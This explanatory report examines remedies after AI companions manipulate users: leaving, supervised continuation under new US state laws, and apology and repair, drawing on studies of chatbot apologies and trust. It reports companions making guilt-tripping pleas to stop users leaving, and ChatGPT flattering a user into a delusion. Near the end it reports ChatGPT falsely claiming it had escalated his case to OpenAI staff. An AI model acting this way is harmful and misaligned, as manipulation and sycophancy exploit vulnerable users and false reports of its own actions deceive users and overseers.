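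People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure, even when leaving hurt. One had set strict rules against returning to the chat, sending a last message or finding a replacement character. That pattern fits the case for leaving by choice, but it doesn't prove that choosing to leave brought closure. People who managed to leave may have been less attached or had more friends to begin with, and those who tried and failed may not have posted about it.

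The researchers turned these findings into four design principles and illustrated them with mock-ups of an app.

- *Closure.* The companion is a cloud, something that everybody expects to disappear, and it has a limited lifespan from the start. When the user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to consider finishing. The companion can also propose the ending itself, telling her that the things she practised "leave with you, not with me". Either way, the app makes clear that the end is final.
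- *Restoration.* After the ending, the app helps her look back at what she gained and then directs her attention to new things, so that she doesn't spend months trying to bring the companion back.
- *Practice.* Role-play serves as rehearsal for a real conversation. A label and a permanent exit button separate the fictional character from the basic companion.
- *Relatedness.* The app reviews what she has done well with the people in her life, encourages her to get back in touch with a friend, and helps her write the message.

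They also want providers to assess how an update might affect attached users before releasing it, phase models out gradually, and let people export their chats. In a "sunset mode", the companion would mention the coming change. Knox and colleagues suggest borrowing a gentler ending from the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet. A neglected Tamagotchi died, which upset the children looking after it, but some well-kept ones found a partner and moved away. A similar story might help users who feel guilty about abandoning a companion.

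Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the designs work. They found no major platform that had introduced a deliberate end-of-life process. They also concede that some users have no accepting friends or community to move on to.

The designs would need changes for a harmed user in any case. She has just learned that her companion used emotional appeals to keep her online, so a plain farewell message from the provider would be safer than one from the companion. Pleas to stay also affect whether she can freely agree to anything else. A built-in lifespan comes too late for a relationship that has already lasted a year. Exported chats could help her understand what happened, but they could also help her rebuild the same companion elsewhere, which is how some of the Reddit users got stuck. If she wants the record but fears the temptation, she could ask a friend to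 keep it.

### Comparing those who leave with those who stay

None of this research followed harmed users to see whether leaving helped. A useful study would recruit people soon after a companion had manipulated them and track three groups for a year or so: those who left, those whose provider cut them off, and those who stayed. It would measure distress, loneliness and time spent with other people, and record whether participants took up another companion and whether it also manipulated them.

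Users who leave and users who stay would differ from the start, because the most attached users are the least likely to leave. To avoid this problem, researchers could offer help with leaving to a randomly chosen half of harmed users, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Ordering harmed users to stay would be unethical. The CESifo experiment shows that trials with thousands of chatbot users are feasible. The Chinese closures also allow a comparison, since Doubao users had three months to read their old chats and Qwen users did not. This comparison is rougher because the two apps may attract different people.

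If both the users who left and those who were cut off did better after a year than those who stayed, providers and regulators would have a good case for ending harmful relationships even when the user objects. If only the users who chose to leave did better, the decision should stay with users, and providers should make leaving easy. If most of the people who were cut off found a similar companion within weeks, regulators would do better to change how companions behave than to shut them down one at a time.

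## The case for continuing under supervision

Some harmed users will stay with their companion whatever the research shows, and others will delete it and start again with a similar one. Supervised continuation is an attempt to make the relationship safer, since these users will have one either way.

### Why let it continue

So many people use AI companions that most users are unlikely to give them up. *AI Companions*, a set of recommendations by Polgar and Ferentinos for the non-profit All Tech Is Human, puts Replika's users at 40 million and cites a finding that 52% of teenagers use AI companions regularly. Some public bodies also supply them. Huntington notes in *AI Companions and Family Law* that New York's Office for the Aging gives them free to older adults.

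Ending a relationship suddenly can also hurt people, as the grief over Replika and GPT-4o showed. Supervision can be much narrower because the provider can match restrictions to the risk. For example, a 14-year-old who has mentioned suicide can get closer attention than an adult who is annoyed about a goodbye.

Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, makes the fullest legal case for this position. Family law supports stable attachments because they help children develop and adults flourish, and it intervenes against abuse and neglect because of the damage they do. Huntington accepts that a chatbot doesn't love anyone back, but argues that a user who feels attached to one is vulnerable anyway, so the state has the same interests in these relationships as in human ones. She wants the law to correct the imbalance of power between companies and users, and she points out that human therapists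 need a licence while chatbots marketed for therapy have faced no similar check.

Family courts use something like supervised continuation when they order supervised visitation, in which a parent who might harm a child sees the child only with a third person present. But courts do this partly to protect the parent's right to the relationship. Jessie's provider has no comparable right to a relationship with the user, so the case for continuing has to rest on how it benefits the user.

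State legislators have done the most to put supervision into practice. California state senator Steve Padilla wrote both of the state's companion chatbot laws. In New York, Senator Gonzalez and Assemblyman Bores sponsored a bill they wrote with Attorney General Letitia James, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Common Sense Media supports the bill even though it thinks nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Character.AI and OpenAI have preferred safeguards they design themselves. Almost all of these supporters want supervision for everyone from the first message, so the case for offering it to someone a chatbot has already harmed partly extends their argument.

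### What each form of supervision catches

Automated monitoring usually means software that scans conversations for signs of crisis, such as talk of suicide, and responds with a hotline number. It can also look for signs of dependence in usage records, such as nightly sessions that keep getting longer. The user who stayed up consoling Jessie never mentioned suicide, so a crisis detector would have missed her. To catch the guilt-tripping, the software has to check the companion's messages as well as hers. That seems feasible, since De Freitas and colleagues counted the pleas in companions' replies to a farewell.

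Because real crises are rare, even accurate software can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis, and the software catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations it would find 90 of the 100 crises and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alert in twelve would be real. These figures are made up, but any detector for a rare event has the same problem. A false alarm does little harm if the software only shows a hotline number, but it could do a lot if it leads to a call to the user's mother.

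Limits on time or role-play don't depend on detecting anything. A daily cap reduces the hours a user can spend with a companion, and a ban on sexual role-play removes one common source of harm. But a single sentence can be enough to manipulate someone, and a user who reaches the cap can open a different app. A cap also creates more goodbyes, and Jessie made her plea during a goodbye.

Parental controls let a parent set such limits and switch features off. They work only if the parent has linked an account and the provider knows the user is a child. Alerts to a trusted person go further by involving someone who knows the user, and an adult could choose a friend. But some users have nobody to choose, and others will stop confiding in the companion once they know it might report them, which also stops the alerts.

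Clinical oversight would put a professional in charge of the riskiest conversations. A therapist could notice a user slowly withdrawing from friends, even when no single message reveals it. But the shortage of therapists is one reason people turn to chatbots, so such oversight can cover only a small share of users.

Outside auditors can read a provider's internal test results and check whether the promised safeguards exist, which users cannot do. But they are less likely than a user to notice what happened in that user's chats, and an audit describes the system only as it was at the time.

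The most thorough form of supervision is to turn the companion into a plain tool. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that people should treat conversational AI mainly as a tool that supports human relationships. They attribute emotional reliance to simulated empathy and excessive validation, which they trace to training that rewards responses people perceive as warm. A tool that never claims to need its users can't use that claim to make them feel guilty. People do confide in plain assistants, though. A user who loved Jessie may also feel that a tool with her name is no longer Jessie, so for that user this form of supervision comes close to termination.

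### What the law requires

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states this year. California and New York have gone furthest, with two laws each. In both states, only the older law was in force at the start of December 2026.

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect expressions of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services; tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
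| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; for known minors, remind them every three hours to take a break | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | For children: time limits, parental controls, crisis alerts, bans on manipulative outputs, outside audits | Prosecutors, up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; harmed children and their parents can also sue |
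| New York, ban on unsafe features | 1 January 2027 | No access for minors to twelve kinds of feature, including emotional appeals | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

The older laws are mostly about suicide and disclosure. New York's law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what makes a protocol reasonable (Mondaq, *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*). California's law was somewhat weaker by the time it was enacted. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 243 lists regular independent audits, but the enacted law doesn't include them (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

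California named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His family says that a chatbot discouraged him from seeking his parents' help. The law passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to a California State Senate press release, despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce. Its default settings limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change them. Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains two gaps:

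- Providers with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This probably covers most specialist companion companies, including whoever runs Character.AI's platform, given its low sale price.
- The repeal of SB 243's duties towards known minors has no delayed start, while the duties replacing them begin in July. Unless another law fills the gap, California's three-hourly break reminder for children lapses for six months.

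New York's new law comes close to turning AI companions into plain tools for anyone under 18. A chatbot may not claim a personal relationship with a minor, express opinions as its own, flatter, or use personal information from a previous session. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from useful educational tools. The start date is slightly uncertain, since the bill itself, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives 1 January 2027, but *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) gives June.

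Jessie's plea would be unlawful under New York's new rules if she made it to a 15-year-old. The lonely adult user gets little from any of the four laws beyond a hotline number and a reminder that Jessie isn't human, which the user already knew. The one exception is that California lets a provider skip age checks if it gives every user the children's protections, so she might benefit if her provider does this. Adults have broader protection elsewhere, at least on paper. China's July 2026 rule on emotional dependence covers them, and since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative AI that distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

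Most of these duties apply before anything has gone wrong. The clearest exceptions are in Adam's Law. From July 2027, a provider that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations in exportable form for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. Some of these requirements also apply once a provider has alerted a parent to an imminent threat. A family in Megan Garcia's position could then see what the chatbot had said, but the provider would not have to explain why the chatbot said it, apologise or compensate them unless a court ordered it to. None of these requirements would apply if a companion manipulated a child but no self-harm occurred.

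Enforcement of the new rules has barely begun. In November, James announced a unit to enforce New York's AI laws, and her office is still hiring for it. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on general consumer protection law.

### Circles of Support and Accountability

Restorative justice has a form of supervised continuation. In a Circle of Support and Accountability, four to six trained volunteers meet regularly with someone who has left prison after a sexual offence. They help with housing, work and medical care, keep the person company, and challenge attitudes and behaviour linked to the offending. An outer circle of professionals trains and supports the volunteers. The first circle began in Canada in 1994, when Harry Nigh, a Mennonite pastor, and some of his parishioners formed a group around a man who had offended repeatedly but did not offend again.

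Early Canadian studies reported very large effects. In one, 60 core members had a 70% lower rate of sexual reoffending over about four and a half years than 60 matched offenders without a circle. But assignment was not random, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. In a 2015 review, Ian Elliott and Gary Zajac found that correcting a statistical error made the main result of a second Canadian study non-significant.

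A randomised trial by the Minnesota Department of Corrections provides better evidence. Its preliminary results, from 2013, compared 31 core members with a control group under ordinary supervision, over an average of two years. Rearrests for any offence were 40% lower in the circles group, and the risk of rearrest was 62% lower in an analysis that also accounted for how soon people were rearrested. The risk of returning to prison for any reason was 84% lower, and the risk of losing release for breaking its conditions was 72% lower. There was no significant reduction in reconvictions, imprisonment for new offences or sexual reoffending. Sexual reoffending is what the circles mainly aimed to prevent, but it is so rare that a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. Grant Duwe's longer follow-up of 100 people, published in 2018, found an 88% lower risk of rearrest for a new sexual offence.

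It isn't obvious who would sit in the centre of a circle around a chatbot, but the provider is the best candidate because neither the model nor the character can usefully attend a meeting. The circle might consist of a clinician, a consumer advocate, an independent engineer and an experienced user. They would meet monthly with a named employee with the authority to order changes, and a regulator or auditor could serve as the outer circle. The harmed user would decide which of her chats the circle could read.

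The accountability half of the model could carry over fairly well, but the support half is harder to transfer. Volunteers offer a core member friendship and practical help that he may badly need. A company needs neither, so it would probably take part only if a law or a settlement required it to. Volunteers can also get to know one person well, but a provider may have millions of users, so a circle would do better to follow one pattern of harm, such as the farewell pleas, than every affected relationship.

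A circle of friends around the user would be easier to set up and might help her a lot, but it would reverse the original arrangement by monitoring the person who was harmed.

### Privacy, profit and the burden on the user

Supervision requires a person or software to read very private conversations. Respondents to All Tech Is Human's survey worried about surveillance "under the guise of safety monitoring". Character.AI's bankruptcy gives this worry some substance, because the data for sale included users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned them, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

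A supporter can reply that the provider already stores the chats, and that good rules limit how it uses them. Adam's Law bans the sale of personal information that a chatbot gathers from children, and New York requires providers to delete age-check data almost immediately. Auditors can also do some supervision without private data by testing a companion from their own accounts. This reply works well for audits and design rules but less well for crisis alerts, which are useless unless they identify someone. Adults should be able to refuse those alerts.

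Critics also object that supervision doesn't change the profit motive. A provider that earns more from longer sessions will look for ways to prolong them that aren't yet banned. It may also try to shape the rules. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

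Penalties can change a company's calculation, at least for harm to children. If a negligent violation of Adam's Law affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, about twice the cash paid for Character.AI's platform at auction. But this deters a company only if it expects to be caught, and no comparable penalty applies when a provider guilt-trips adults. The critics are largely right about current law here, though a legislature could fix this by extending the ban on emotional appeals to cover adults.

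Finally, supervision can leave the harmed user with most of the work. She has to notice the break reminder, adjust the settings, report the incident and perhaps sue, while attached to the system she is supposed to be monitoring. Parents have similar tasks. The best protections need no action from her. A default time limit or a ban on pleas works even if she never opens the settings menu, but a reminder that Jessie isn't human works only if she changes her own behaviour.

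### How to tell whether it works

A trial could recruit harmed users who have already decided to stay and randomly give half of them a supervised version of the same companion. After about six months, researchers would compare distress, loneliness, hours of use and how often the companion had manipulated them again. They would also need to track who had moved to an unsupervised app. Otherwise, a very strict version could look safe because the people most at risk had stopped using it. Testing time limits, alerts and bans on emotional appeals separately would show which ones help enough to justify the intrusion.

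Researchers could make a cheaper comparison using the new laws. Many of the protections stop at 18, and users a few months under that age should otherwise be much like users a few months over it.

The official statistics will be less informative. From July 2027, SB 243 requires providers to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. A higher number could mean more crises, better detection or more false alarms. For users like Jessie, it would be more useful to repeat the farewell test on every major companion a few times a year and publish the share of replies that pressure the user to stay.

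## The case for apology and repair

The user who stayed up past midnight might learn from a published farewell test that her AI companion still pleads with people to stay, but she couldn't learn from it why the companion pleaded with her or whether anyone at the company thinks that was wrong.

People who have suffered harm often want whoever is responsible to admit it, explain it and assure them that it won't happen again. Deleting the app gives the user none of this, and a monitor that may catch the next plea doesn't account for the last one. The provider can give her all three, even if she never opens the app again. Szanton (2025) notes that apologies between people can also restore trust and make the injured person more willing to reconcile. Fan, Su and colleagues (2024) observe in *Minion* that companion platforms rarely acknowledge harm or take responsibility in the way users would expect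 from a person.

### What repair would consist of

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, divides a full apology into twelve components. In its example, a waiter looks at a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. The waiter can get through most of the components in half a minute by saying, "Sorry, I was careless. I've damaged your book. I'll keep my phone away." But the component called *demonstration* comes only when the waiter replaces the book and puts the phone away. A chatbot can produce the words of an apology instantly, but the provider usually has to carry out the demonstration.

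For the lonely user, the four parts of repair might look like this:

- *Acknowledgment.* The provider confirms in writing that the app sent her the plea, and recognises that it played on her guilt and cost her sleep. If customer support had told her that she misread a joke, the provider corrects that record.
- *Responsibility.* Someone with authority over the product tells her how the pleas came about and accepts the company's part in them. For serious wrongs by an organisation, the American Association for Physician Leadership's *the organizational apology* wants senior leaders to show candour, remorse and a commitment to change.
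- *Amends.* The company refunds her subscription or pays for counselling with a therapist she chooses. It should ask which she prefers. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) cites research in which people who think in terms of relationships responded particularly well to an apology, while those with a more utilitarian outlook responded better to compensation.
- *Change.* The provider removes the pleas for every user and shows her evidence that they have stopped.

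Nearly all the research so far is about the cheapest of these, the words that the chatbot produces.

### What users do after a conflict

Fan and colleagues collected 146 complaints about AI companions that users posted on six social media platforms between January 2023 and August 2024. They excluded arguments that users had enjoyed as part of a role-play. The largest group, 37 posts, often involved discrimination or exclusion, as when a companion told a lesbian user that she should try being bisexual. Many posters had tried to mend the relationship and shared tips, such as using a gentler tone or steering the companion towards an apology. They also resented the platforms' safety measures, because deleting a conversation erased part of their shared history with the companion.

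The researchers then built Minion, a browser extension for Character.AI and Talkie, another companion app. When the user clicks a help button, Minion suggests four replies, which can range from gentle persuasion to an ultimatum. For a week, 22 experienced users tried it in 274 conversations with characters that the researchers had written to start arguments like those in the complaints. Participants themselves judged whether they had resolved each conflict. The suggested criteria were that the companion had changed its behaviour, apologised and shown respect for their values, and that they hadn't had to give up those values.

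Participants resolved 94% of the conflicts, all but 16. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because conversations averaged about 24 turns, so a participant wrote around twelve messages in each. Some task instructions also told participants to obtain an apology, and the study didn't check whether the same character was just as controlling a week later. In the researchers' illustration, Amy objects when her AI boyfriend criticises her short skirt, and Minion suggests that she offer to "dress a bit more conservatively". He eventually tells her to wear what she wants, but Amy has made all the effort to reconcile.

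Fan and colleagues conclude that emotional attachment motivates people to attempt repair. The complaints support this better than the trial, because its participants had no history with the characters and earned $2 per task. Even so, participants adapted to the relationship each character represented, tending to reason gently with a "mother" or "girlfriend" and to get tough with an arrogant rich man. One participant would threaten a virtual husband with divorce, wait for him to back down and then turn affectionate. Another found her manipulativeness unsettling and "completely different from my persona in real-life intimate relationships".

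In ten of the 16 cases where arguing failed, the character stuck rigidly to a bigoted or controlling position. In three, the output broke down into repeated phrases, and in one the participant gave up after the character admitted to cheating. In the other two, the platform blocked the companion's reply for breaking its guidelines just as the participant tried to set a boundary or get an acknowledgment, though it had let the original insult through. So in twelve of the 16 cases, the obstacle was the character's persona or the platform's rules, which a user can't change by choosing better words.

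For this reason, Fan and colleagues don't want tools like Minion to become the main remedy. They warn that such tools could make it normal for hurt users to do the platform's safety work. Their study is good evidence that some users want repair and that a user and a chatbot can't complete it by themselves.

### Which apologies people prefer

The wording of a chatbot's apology matters. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology in an experiment with 162 people. A *rote* apology was a bare "I'm sorry". An *explanatory* one added the cause of the mistake, and an *empathic* one described its effect on the user. Participants read short scenes in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user named Alice, and chose between two apologies at a time. The same correction followed either apology.

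| Mistake | Cause given in the explanatory apology | What participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | The chatbot hadn't allowed for the time zone | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who likes problem-solving | Stereotypes in its training data | Empathic; no clear difference between the other two |
| Citing an article that doesn't exist | It generates text from patterns without checking it | No clear preference |

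About half of those who picked an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. In the career scene, however, some participants thought the chatbot was blaming its training data. The user of a manipulative AI companion could easily have the same reaction. "My training rewarded longer conversations" sounds like an excuse, even if it is true, unless someone takes responsibility for the training.

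People also disagreed about whether the career advice called for an apology. In their written comments, 40% treated it as a minor error and 19% as a major one. A provider that sends everyone the same apology will therefore misjudge many of them, which is a reason to ask harmed users what the incident meant to them.

The experiment measured which apology people liked for somebody else's problem, and every scene ended with Alice satisfied. The researchers also chose only mistakes that a user could spot and the chatbot could fix. This excluded flattery and responses that bait the user into a trap, the errors on their list closest to manipulation.

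### Whether apologies restore trust

Harland and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2023. This research grew out of work on service robots and included systems such as a robot barista and a chatbot that handled customer complaints. Earlier experiments had found that an apology could help repair trust, but the results were mixed. In one, people liked the robot again but did not think it much more intelligent. Few researchers had worked on the abilities an AI system would need to back up an apology: working out what it did wrong, explaining the cause and adapting its behaviour.

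Repeated mistakes make it harder to repair trust with words. The World Economic Forum (2023) summarised an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. The robot responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, and none of them fully repaired its trustworthiness.

Newer experiments have studied chatbots. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust*, found that an apology or a technical explanation raised trust compared with no repair attempt, but asking the user for help did not. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, their journal article reports an experiment with 261 people in which apologies and explanations restored trust about equally well. People who got explanations were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

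*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) comes closest to the situation of an AI companion. Its 120 participants made small talk with Drew, a friendly social chatbot, which then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself corrected the statement. All three corrections changed people's beliefs to a similar degree, but participants corrected by Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups.

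Some participants took the correction as a sign of Drew's character. "It tells me that he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong," one wrote. But the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had learned nothing. In the group that heard from the expert, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a wish to lie. That suspicion was wrong, but it would be reasonable towards a companion whose friendliness serves to keep people online.

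An apology can improve people's ratings of a robot even when the robot leaves the repair to them. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that froze, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. In one condition the robot said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes needed. Participants rated it above a robot that carried on as if nothing had happened.

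None of these experiments involved serious harm. A misplaced puzzle piece wastes a few seconds, and no participant had lost sleep, money or a child. Researchers are only starting to vary how serious the error is. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to compare minor and serious robot errors, but in a simulated warehouse.

The kind of wrong differs too. Psychologists distinguish failures of competence, such as a wrong fact, from failures of integrity, such as dishonesty. A chatbot can win back trust after a wrong fact by correcting it. A guilt-tripping farewell that a company designed to lengthen sessions is a failure of integrity, and if it works, it involves no failure of competence. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's lab study of robots, *Would You Trust Me Now*, found that integrity violations did more damage to moral trust,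 while competence violations affected trust in performance. An apology that works for a wrong fact may therefore not work for a year of manipulation.

### The danger of trusting an unchanged companion

If apologies did work that well, they could expose users to more of the harm being apologised for. Suppose a companion pleads with a user to stay at 37% of goodbyes, like the manipulative apps in the farewell audit. After learning about the pleas, she cuts back to ten evenings a month and gets about four pleas. Then the companion's moving apology brings her back to 25 evenings. If the provider has changed nothing, she now gets about nine pleas a month, and she probably confides more as well.

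*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) shows how strongly a message can affect trust. Its 300 participants identified shapes or animals with help from a simulated AI that was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again. Before the last phase, some participants read that the model had received an update, while others read an apology, a promise, a denial or nothing. The AI was equally accurate in every group, but those who read about the update ended up trusting it more than they had before it made any mistakes. Some recovery of trust made sense here because the AI had improved, but a company could send the same message without updating anything.

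An apology in a chat is not a reliable sign that the AI has changed its answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 language models on their answers and collected 32,340 replies. A third of the replies included an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Keeping it was often right, since the challenges were scripted and many of the original answers were presumably correct.

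Attached users may be the most exposed. In the experiment with Drew, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction, but not when the correction came from elsewhere. Sen and Lee advise designers to treat rapport as groundwork for later repair. This is sensible for a chatbot that gets nutrition facts wrong, but if a companion manipulates people through their attachment, building rapport would strengthen that attachment. Human likeness may add to the problem. Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, argue from two experiments that minor errors seem more normal in a humanlike chatbot, so users are less inclined to look for the cause.

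Supporters of repair can answer that this objection applies to apology without change, which they don't count as repair. They think trust should follow verified change. The provider would first remove the pleas, then have an outsider repeat the farewell test, and only then apologise and give the user the results from before and after the change. If it hadn't fixed the problem yet, it would have to tell her so. An honest apology of this kind might well lower her trust, which would be appropriate if the companion still pleads.

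This answer is right in principle, but it assumes that users pay attention to the test results. A user who misses her companion may read the apology, feel relieved and skip the results. To test this, researchers could have adult volunteers use a companion that makes mild guilt appeals when users say goodbye. After a week, the researchers would remove the appeals for a randomly chosen half. They would then split each half into four groups, which would receive an apology, an accurate report from an independent tester, both or neither. Over the following month, the researchers would track trust, hours of use and how much the volunteers confided in the companion.

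Researchers would need to count errors in both directions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks for ways to reduce over-reliance on AI advice without causing an equal rise in under-reliance. With AI companions, over-reliance would mean confiding in one that still manipulates, and under-reliance would mean avoiding one that no longer does. If an apology raised trust as much in an unchanged companion as in a corrected one, it would expose users to further manipulation. If a tester's report prevented that misplaced trust without driving people away from the corrected companion, providers would have good reason to publish one with every apology. An ethics board would probably exclude anyone already in distress, so the results would be least certain for the users who most need protection.

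## Whether an AI system or its maker can apologise and be held to account

Even with a tester's report, the user has to decide what a chatbot's "I'm sorry" is worth, and whether she should want an apology from the company instead.

### The argument that chatbots cannot apologise

*Chatbot apologies*, by the philosophers P.D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz, starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a *categorical apology*, his term for a full apology, the weightiest kind. Among other things, the person apologising admits the facts, accepts blame that is rightly theirs, commits to reform and feels sorrow. The recorded "We apologize for the delay" on a bank's phone line has two of the twelve features, or perhaps a few more.

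Smith treats the list as an ideal, and many sincere apologies lack something on it. A chatbot's apology could therefore fall short of the ideal and still be an apology. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in four steps for a stronger conclusion, that a chatbot's apology is never more of an apology than the bank's recording.

1. *Apologising is an act.* "I apologise" resembles an umpire's call, because saying it in the right circumstances does something. Even a chatbot that could state facts might lack the standing to do this.
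2. *The act needs first-person attitudes.* Someone who apologises has to believe "I did this to you". A chatbot produces "I" because its training text is full of people saying "I", and echoing their words doesn't supply the belief. If you hear a stranger say "I am angry", you conclude that the stranger is angry, not that you are.
3. *It also needs moral agency.* Accepting an apology presupposes that the other party answers for its conduct and can commit to changing it. Chatbots, on this view, can't make plans or sustain a relationship. They also apologise to anyone who complains. A user opened a new chat with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that an earlier wrong answer had cost him $130, and Copilot was "really sorry to hear that", with no evidence that the earlier chat had happened.
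4. *Pretending doesn't help.* Users could treat the output as a make-believe apology, but they would gain nothing from it outside the make-believe.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, but that users can learn about the world by treating them as meaningful. If a friend tells you to look up from Orion's belt, you can find the right stars even though there is no hunter in the sky. Likewise, you can pretend that a chatbot is asserting that your train leaves at nine, and then catch the train. But if you pretend that the chatbot is sorry, you can infer only that, within the pretence, it regrets what it did and has resolved to do better.

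Some users of AI companions might not mind a fictional apology, because they regard the relationship as fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) discusses Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo. She says she doesn't believe he is real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real". An apology from Leo could move her as a scene in a novel might. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz reply that companies don't sell companions as fiction, since Replika's website advertises "the AI companion who cares". A simpler reply is that the harm extended beyond the story. Jessie's plea made the user lose sleep, and a fictional apology can't settle that.

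### ChatGPT's apology to Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, the founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI, ChatGPT then persuaded him over about three weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He spent more than 300 hours talking to it and asked over 50 times for a reality check, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. With its help he wrote warnings to bodies such as the US National Security Agency. He stopped believing in the discoveries after consulting Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot, which put the chance that they were true close to zero.

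These are one side's allegations, but the main events have other support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole conversation of more than a million words. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports a similar story from Adler's analysis.

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the theory, then apologised after a long exchange. The table compares the passage quoted in the complaint with Smith's list.

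| Smith's feature | ChatGPT's apology to Brooks |
|---|---|
| 1. Admits the facts | Partly. It "reinforced a narrative", but one that "felt airtight" |
| 2. Accepts responsibility | In words: "That's on me" |
| 3. Comes from the party to blame | Doubtful, since OpenAI designed and ran the system |
| 4. Names each harm | Largely. It lists his time, energy, credibility and trust |
| 5. Names the moral principle | Only by implication: he deserved "more verification and less confidence" |
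| 6. Rests on a principle both sides share | No clear sense in which ChatGPT could be committed to one |
| 7. Treats the victim as a moral agent | In words: "You have every right to be upset" |
| 8. Expresses unconditional regret | Partly. It adds that its training is "to help construct, not to deceive" |
| 9. Reaches the victim | Yes |
| 10. Commits to reform and redress | No |
| 11. Has sincere intentions behind it | No evidence. It came only after Brooks kept pressing |
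| 12. Has fitting emotions behind it | No evidence beyond "I take that seriously" |

The wording is better than that of many human apologies. It does well on the features of an apology that depend only on the text, but badly on those that depend on who is speaking or what happens next. Another message, from 24 May, included the line "I don't know how to make it right" and ended with an assurance that this time Brooks wouldn't have to find out alone what was real. That was an odd thing to offer him, because he needed to get away from the chat.

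### The report that ChatGPT never sent

According to Adler's account, quoted in Futurism, Brooks also wanted OpenAI to fix ChatGPT for other users. He asked ChatGPT to alert the company, and it answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he demanded proof, it said it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that staff would review the conversation as a "high-severity incident".

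None of this was true. Adler had spent four years at OpenAI and knew that ChatGPT had no such ability, but he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added one. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

Users can reach OpenAI's staff by reporting a conversation, either from the message concerned or through a web form, according to the company's help pages. Trained reviewers may also read conversations that automated monitoring flags as suggesting a serious risk of suicide, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. The monitoring software starts that process, so a user can't trigger it by asking ChatGPT to file a complaint. OpenAI warns callers that its automated phone line cannot submit a report, start an escalation or guarantee a follow-up.

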